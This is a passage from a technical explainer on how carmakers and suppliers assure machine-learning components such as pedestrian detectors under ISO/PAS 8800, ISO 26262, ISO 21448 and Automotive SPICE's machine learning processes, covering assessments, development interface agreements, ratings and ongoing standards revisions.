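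The supplier has to define measures that reduce the risk from the network's errors and argue that these measures work. In Hawkins's example, software in front of the network can reject images that are too dark or noisy, which can trigger a safe state in the larger system. The vehicle also has parallel sources of information. For the pedestrian detector, one would be a radar, which helps only if it does not tend to miss the same people as the camera. The supplier must also examine how differences between the development computer and the vehicle's hardware could affect safety, which is one reason to test the deployed model separately.

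SUP.11 already requires the supplier to manage data quality. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a safety analysis of the data, in which the supplier examines how a flaw could lead to a violated safety requirement. For example, if the data contains too few foggy images, the supplier treats the shortage as a possible cause of an accident, assigns it a countermeasure and links it to the AI safety requirement.

Hawkins groups data requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In the example, completeness means having images for each viable combination of conditions. Of the six listed features, three have four values and three have three, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes of sign would take 74,304 images, and the data set has about 52,000. Some combinations cannot occur, but if most can, the real photographs would not be enough. The developers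 fill gaps with altered images, using mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain.

### Testing and the assurance argument

The supplier has to test each AI component separately, where possible, and again after integration. Each component test case needs pass/fail criteria, which Automotive SPICE 4.0 did not list for the machine learning test approach. In Hawkins's example, people who took no part in development create the verification data and add images of extreme cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light.

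The selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This is useful but limited evidence about the pedestrian in fog, because the haze is artificial and its level is not a visibility distance in metres. If the training images contained similar haze, the network may also have learned to handle simulated haze better than real fog. A supplier would need at least some images of real fog to show that the simulated results also hold there.

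The assurance argument brings such results together. For the pedestrian detector, the main claim might be that it meets its allocated safety requirements throughout the defined input space. Supporting claims would cover the requirements, data, design and tests, each with its own evidence. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step, such as the assumption that artificial haze represents fog. This is much harder with only a folder of test reports, which does not show which result supports which claim.

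### Monitoring after release

ISO/PAS 8800's clause on operation fills much of the gap left by the MLE processes. Its topics include field data collection, evaluation of risks found in the field, countermeasures and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. If reports from customers' cars showed that the detector often missed people on electric scooters, the supplier would have to reconsider its safety claim as well as its next data set. ISO also lists retraining, re-validation, re-approval and redeployment as topics, so a retrained network needs new evidence.

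### Revisions under way

ISO is revising all three documents. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies, but the third edition has reached the draft International Standard stage, at which national standards bodies vote. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* and *Part 8*, twelve-week ballots on those parts began on 14 October 2026 and should end in early January 2027. The draft scope exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears.

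The plans for machine learning are less clear. The published scopes of Parts 5 and 8 do not mention it, and both still exclude nominal performance. Part 6 matters more for machine learning, and *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives 21 October 2024 as the start of Part 6's revision and lists a working draft. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, the testing company UL forecasts updated software requirements, but the forecast comes from outside the committee. For now, a supplier can use ISO/PAS 8800, whose Annex C compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning and whose Annex F deals with identifying software units in neural networks. Both annexes are informative.

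The second edition of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, and the scope statement so far matches that of the 2022 edition.

ISO has also begun converting ISO/PAS 8800 into a full standard. It marked the document for revision in February 2026 and abandoned a plan for a two-part PAS. On 7 October it registered two parts of a new International Standard: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle. Part 2 is to apply to any AI technology, and later parts are to set more detailed requirements for methods such as machine learning. Registration only starts the drafting, so a supplier developing a detector now will have to work with the 2024 text.

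## How a carmaker examines a supplier of a learned component

A carmaker that buys a pedestrian detector examines the supplier several times between selection and release. ISO 26262 classifies the last three steps in the table as confirmation measures.

| Step | Who carries it out | What they examine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential analysis, before the contract | Assessors, usually for the carmaker | One example project | A view of whether the supplier could deliver |
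| Development interface agreement, at the start | Carmaker and supplier | Who does which safety work | An agreed division of responsibilities |
| Automotive SPICE assessment, during development | At least two assessors | The project's processes | A capability level for each process |
| Confirmation reviews, during development | Someone who did not write the document | Important safety documents, such as the hazard analysis | A judgement on whether the document is sound |
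| Functional safety audit, during development | An auditor | Whether the project carries out the safety processes | A list of findings |
| Functional safety assessment, before release | A safety assessor | Whether the product achieves functional safety | A recommendation to accept, accept with conditions or reject |

### Before the contract

A carmaker can require a potential analysis, a shortened assessment set out in VDA's *Automotive SPICE® Potential Analysis* (2024), before it awards a contract. Assessors look at one example project, take fewer samples than in a full assessment and go no higher than capability level 1. Because the evidence comes from a single project, the result has limited validity, and the parties have to agree on how long they will accept it.

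None of its 13 processes covers machine learning. Project management, configuration management, process quality assurance and problem resolution are always in scope. The other nine cover requirements, system and software engineering, cybersecurity, change requests and work with partners.

VDA also leaves out staffing and any systematic check of qualifications, because the people on the example project may not work on the carmaker's product. This makes sense for a quick check, but it means that a supplier with very few machine learning engineers could do well. A carmaker buying a detector would therefore be wise to add questions based on MLE.1, MLE.4 and SUP.11, and to choose an example project in which the supplier trained a network.

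ISO 26262 has its own requirements for choosing a supplier, in clause 5 of Part 8. The carmaker must consider whether each candidate can develop a comparable product at the required ASIL. In its request for quotation, it must ask for compliance with ISO 26262 and include any relevant safety requirements already available.

### The development interface agreement

The same clause requires a development interface agreement (DIA) between the carmaker and the chosen supplier. In it, the two companies name their safety managers, divide the safety activities and agree which documents they will exchange. For the pedestrian detector, the carmaker would normally do the hazard analysis and pass on safety requirements with their ASILs, and the supplier would return its safety analyses and test results.

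For a learned component, the agreement should also settle who supplies the images of foggy roads, who decides how many missed pedestrians are acceptable, who collects data from customers' cars, and who pays if the network needs retraining.

The parties must also agree on who may change the detector's settings after delivery. Detectors typically give each box a score between 0 and 1, and the software ignores boxes below a cut-off. If the carmaker raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 to reduce unnecessary braking, the detector will miss more people, and the supplier's test results at 0.5 will no longer apply. The cut-off fits the definition of an application parameter, a stored value that changes how software behaves. In the March 2026 draft of its guidelines, VDA suggests recording responsibility for such parameters in an addendum to the DIA. If another party can change them and nobody has defined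 the responsibilities, the assessor must lower the rating of a practice in project management (MAN.3).

### Deciding what to assess

The carmaker is the sponsor of the Automotive SPICE assessment, which means it commissions and pays for the assessment and agrees its scope with the lead assessor. If the supplier trains the detector, the machine learning plug-in belongs in the scope, and usually the software plug-in does too. A carmaker that chose only the software plug-in could receive good ratings that did not cover how the network was trained.

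VDA does not prescribe target levels, and its example of a scope uses level 1 for all ten processes listed.

Once the parties have agreed on the scope, the assessor can remove a process only with the sponsor's approval. Missing evidence normally results in a rating of N (not achieved) because a supplier could otherwise improve its results by not doing the work. For example, it could avoid a poor MLE.4 rating by not testing its network at all.

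The project must have performed each process in scope at least once before the assessment. If the supplier has not yet trained a network, the carmaker should postpone the assessment of MLE.4, or leave it out from the start and document the reason, because an N at that stage would not measure how well the supplier tests.

### Models and data from other companies

If the supplier buys the trained network from a specialist company, section 2.5.3 of the guidelines applies. It covers products developed outside the assessed project, such as open-source software, purchased products and work by subcontractors. The assessor examines how the supplier specified the software, fitted it into the architecture, integrated it and tested it, and how the supplier monitors a contracted developer (ACQ.4). The assessor does not rate how the other company wrote the software.

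VDA does not mention machine learning models or data sets in this section, so applying it to them is an inference. By analogy, a supplier that buys a network from a specialist would still need requirements for it (MLE.1) and its own tests (MLE.4), while the specialist would train it. The carmaker may then need a separate assessment of the specialist, because the supplier's SUP.11 evidence would not show what data the network was trained on.

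Open-source networks are harder to examine. Many developers start from a network that somebody else trained on public images and train it further on their own. For open-source software, VDA expects the supplier to comply with the licence and define acceptance criteria. A supplier can do both for a downloaded network but may have nobody to ask about the original images, which makes tests on the supplier's own independent data even more important.

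Bought-in labelling is simpler, because the guidelines give external video labellers as an example of what the data management system may have to support. The supplier is still responsible for checking the labels.

A carmaker sometimes provides products or software to its supplier. If it breaks an agreement about them, the assessor records this in the report but does not lower the supplier's rating for it. The same approach would be fair for data, for example if the carmaker promised 50,000 images of fog and delivered 5,000. But the detector would still lack the images, so the carmaker could not treat the unchanged rating as evidence that there is no problem.

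### AI tools used by developers

The machine learning plug-in covers neural networks in the product. If a developer uses an AI assistant to write the braking code, the assessor rates that work as ordinary software engineering under SWE.3. In an example in section 2.5.5 of the guidelines, a developer generates source code with an AI tool, reviews it and corrects it where necessary. The assessor makes spot checks and does not lower the rating if the code matches the design and the coding rules.

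VDA justifies the review by saying that AI tools produce inaccurate or unusable results "just as often as good ones". It gives no data, and the claim looks too pessimistic for current coding tools. Review is still sensible because even a rare error can matter in braking code. The guidelines also advise assessors to consider whether the supplier keeps the prompts, approves the tools and records their versions, since a tool's behaviour can change.

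An AI tool that labels training images affects the product more directly. If it regularly fails to label people in wheelchairs, the detector may learn to miss them too. The tool never runs in the car, but its output becomes training data, so the supplier has to check it under SUP.11. ISO 26262 also requires developers to consider whether a tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product, or fail to detect one, and how likely they are to notice if it does.

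### The assessment and the rating

VDA recommends at least four weeks between agreeing on an assessment and carrying it out. If the team rates the MLE processes, it must have enough knowledge of machine learning. The assessors choose work samples that cover the whole range of ASILs in scope. They should normally disregard a document that the supplier created shortly before the assessment. They present provisional ratings at the end of the assessment, and the report normally follows within four weeks.

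Suppose the supplier's plan for testing the detector omits the number of images for several scenarios, but the rest of the testing is good. The assessors rate MLE.4 as follows:

| Process attribute | Rating |
|---|---|
| PA 1.1, process performance | L |
| PA 2.1, process performance management | F |
| PA 2.2, work product management | F |

MLE.4 is at level 1 because level 2 requires an F on PA 1.1. It rises to level 2 if the supplier adds the missing numbers, completes the tests and earns that F.

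Even then, the carmaker does not know whether finding 98% of pedestrians is safe enough. A supplier that tested its component equally well against a 90% requirement could also reach level 2.

Whether a threshold is safe depends on the car. Suppose the carmaker accepts one hazardous miss per million kilometres, and the detector misses 2% of the people it needs to find. In a car with a driver, the detector might be needed only when the driver fails to react, perhaps once in 20,000 kilometres. A driverless car might need it every 10 kilometres. All these figures are illustrative.

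| Car | Detector needed | Hazardous misses |
|---|---|---|
| With a driver | Once per 20,000 km | One per 1,000,000 km |
| Driverless | Once per 10 km | One per 500 km |

The detector just meets the limit in the first car and exceeds it by a factor of 2,000 in the second, but the MLE.4 rating is the same in both.

A carmaker should also read the ratings behind any average. If three teams within a project test three networks in different ways, the assessors can rate each team's work separately and combine the results. They count N as 0, P as 1, L as 2 and F as 3, and may give each team a weight. In one of VDA's examples, an N with a weight of 30%, a P with 20% and an F with 50% give 1.7, which rounds to L. If the N belonged to the pedestrian detector, the carmaker would not see it from the combined rating. Weights may reflect safety risk, but also revenue. Weights of 70%, 10% and 20% for the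 same three ratings would give 0.7, which rounds to P. The assessment report must include the separate ratings and the reasons for the weights.

Assessors also may not lower the rating of one process merely because another was rated poorly. A P for data management (SUP.11) does not by itself lower the rating for training (MLE.3), even though the network learned from that data. A weakness in one process can affect another's rating only through practices that explicitly refer to another process, such as those on consistency.

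According to VDA, assessment results normally support reliable conclusions about a project for 12 months, or less if the work moves or the processes change. The results are confidential and the sponsor owns them by default, so a second carmaker interested in the same detector may have to ask permission to see them or commission its own assessment.

### Confirmation measures and independence

ISO 26262 sets four degrees of independence for confirmation measures:

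- I0: the measure is recommended, and anyone who performs it must not have created the work under review
- I1: the measure is required, and a different person must perform it
- I2: the measure is required, and the reviewer must come from outside the team and have a different direct superior
- I3: the measure is required, and the reviewer must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product

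The degree generally rises with the ASIL:

| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety analyses and safety case | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety audit | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | I0 | I2 | I3 |

The hazard analysis always needs the most independent review because every later safety requirement depends on it. If the analysts rate a hazard too low, the project will apply weaker measures throughout.

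ISO 26262 only recommends the audit and the assessment at ASIL B, the rating the pedestrian detector received in the earlier example of a car with a driver. It requires both at ASIL C, the rating the same failure received in the self-driving car. A carmaker that wants an independent safety assessment of an ASIL B detector should therefore include the assessment in the DIA.

The audit is the measure closest to an Automotive SPICE assessment, since both concern processes. But a safety auditor might check whether the supplier analysed how memory faults could change the network's weights, an analysis that no MLE practice requires. If the supplier's quality assurance of process activities consists only of Automotive SPICE assessments, the assessor must lower the rating of that practice in SUP.1.

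The functional safety assessor examines both the product and the process, using the safety case, the confirmation reviews and the audit findings. For the detector, the assessor judges the supplier's contribution. The carmaker also needs an assessment of the complete braking function. Someone with the necessary authority at the carmaker then decides whether to release the function for production.

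### How SOTIF and AI safety evidence enters

A functional safety assessment under ISO 26262 alone can end in a recommendation to accept a detector that often misses people in fog, because nothing has malfunctioned. The carmaker therefore also needs evidence under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and can most simply require it in the development interface agreement (DIA).

Under ISO 21448, the supplier would report the detector's known weaknesses and its results for each scenario. The carmaker would combine this information with results from test drives of the complete car and compare the remaining risk with the acceptance criterion. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the supplier would also provide an assurance argument for the network, which the carmaker could use in the car's safety case.

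Much of the necessary material already exists if the supplier has done the MLE processes well. The matches below are based on the content of the documents and are not an official mapping.

| Automotive SPICE work product | Use as ISO evidence | What the supplier or carmaker must add |
|---|---|---|
| ML requirements (MLE.1) | Starting point for AI safety requirements | Links to vehicle-level safety requirements and their ASILs |
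| ML data requirements (MLE.1) | Data set requirements under ISO/PAS 8800 | Reasons why these data are sufficient for safety |
| Data quality approach and data collection (SUP.11) | Evidence on the data set lifecycle | Safety analysis of flaws in the data |
| ML architecture (MLE.2) | Description of the design | Measures against wrong outputs, and evidence that they work |
| Training approach and trained model (MLE.3) | Evidence on how the supplier developed the network | Justification of the training methods for safety |
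| Test approach and results (MLE.4) | Verification evidence, including results for known SOTIF scenarios | Search for unknown scenarios, and tests in the vehicle |
| No counterpart | Hazard analysis and ASIL | All of it, under ISO 26262 |
| No counterpart | Acceptance criteria and validation targets | All of it, under ISO 21448 |
| No counterpart | Safety case and AI assurance argument | All of it, under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 |

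The capability rating can also serve as general evidence. VDA describes its hardware processes as what ISO 26262 calls "evidence of compliance with standards that support quality management". VDA is referring to Part 8, clause 5, which also governs the DIA. It adds that these processes complement but do not replace ISO 26262's separate evaluation of purchased hardware parts.

Extending this statement to the MLE processes is an inference, but it seems reasonable because assessors rate both groups with the same method and neither group is limited to safety-related products. If it holds, a good MLE.4 rating would support the claim that the supplier works in an orderly way, but the carmaker would still need the test results.

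### Evidence from trial projects

In the master's thesis *Verifikation standardisierter Referenzprozesse zur Entwicklung von ML-Komponenten im Automobilkontext*, supervised partly from Volkswagen, Bergmann (2024) tested whether the machine learning processes can support a safety argument. Bergmann built a traffic sign recogniser by following MLE.1 to MLE.4 and SUP.11, training it in three iterations, and then looked for places in published safety arguments where the processes could provide evidence.

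The thesis concludes that level 1 or higher can count as one piece of evidence for safety but is never sufficient alone, because so much depends on the requirements. This supports the division in the table above. However, the trial was small, the recogniser was not meant for a real car, and Bergmann both applied the processes and judged them. The trial shows that a developer can follow the processes, but not that following them makes a product safer.

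Grundstein, Burger and Schöck (2024), in *Adaptation of the Automotive Product Development Process for AI Development*, tried a broader approach in two vehicle projects. One used AI to help stabilise an electric trailer, and the other used it to estimate the charge of an electric car's battery. The three consultants started from Automotive SPICE and added steps for AI, including monitoring after release and the disposal of old data. They write that Automotive SPICE does not address the specifics of AI, which fits version 3.1 but not 4.0, so their results are only indirect evidence about the MLE processes.

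Grundstein and colleagues write that the adapted process increased reliability and functional safety. They give no measurements in their discussion, and without a comparison it is hard to know how much the process contributed. Their account of the problems is more useful. The teams lacked firm criteria for deciding when the training data were representative enough to move on. Repeated rounds of training made costs hard to estimate and fitted badly with customers' fixed review dates. One team had to replace a processor it had already bought because the requirements changed during development.

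Harman expects version 4.1 to drop the practice on resource consumption objectives, which is relevant to the processor problem. A carmaker can reduce the risk by requiring early tests on the intended chip. It can also tie review dates to results, such as a detection rate on new images of fog, rather than to the end of a development phase.

### Combined or separate assessments

A carmaker could send one team to do the Automotive SPICE assessment and the safety assessment together. The main advantage is that both need many of the same documents and people, so an engineer would have to explain the detector's test scenarios only once. A joint team may also notice contradictions more easily, for example if the safety requirement specifies 98% for each scenario but the test plan specifies only 98% overall.

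The case against combining them is stronger for the judgement itself. Automotive SPICE assessors work from representative samples, while a safety assessor must focus on whatever could cause the most harm, even if it is a single unusual scenario. The timing also differs, because a process assessment is most useful while the supplier still has time to improve, but the safety assessor needs the final test results. And a team that has just rated the supplier at level 2 may find it awkward to recommend rejecting the product a day later.

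Sharing documents and some interviews therefore makes sense, but the safety assessor should reach a separate conclusion and write a separate report. The safety assessor also has to check which version of the network the evidence describes, because the supplier may have retrained it since the interviews.
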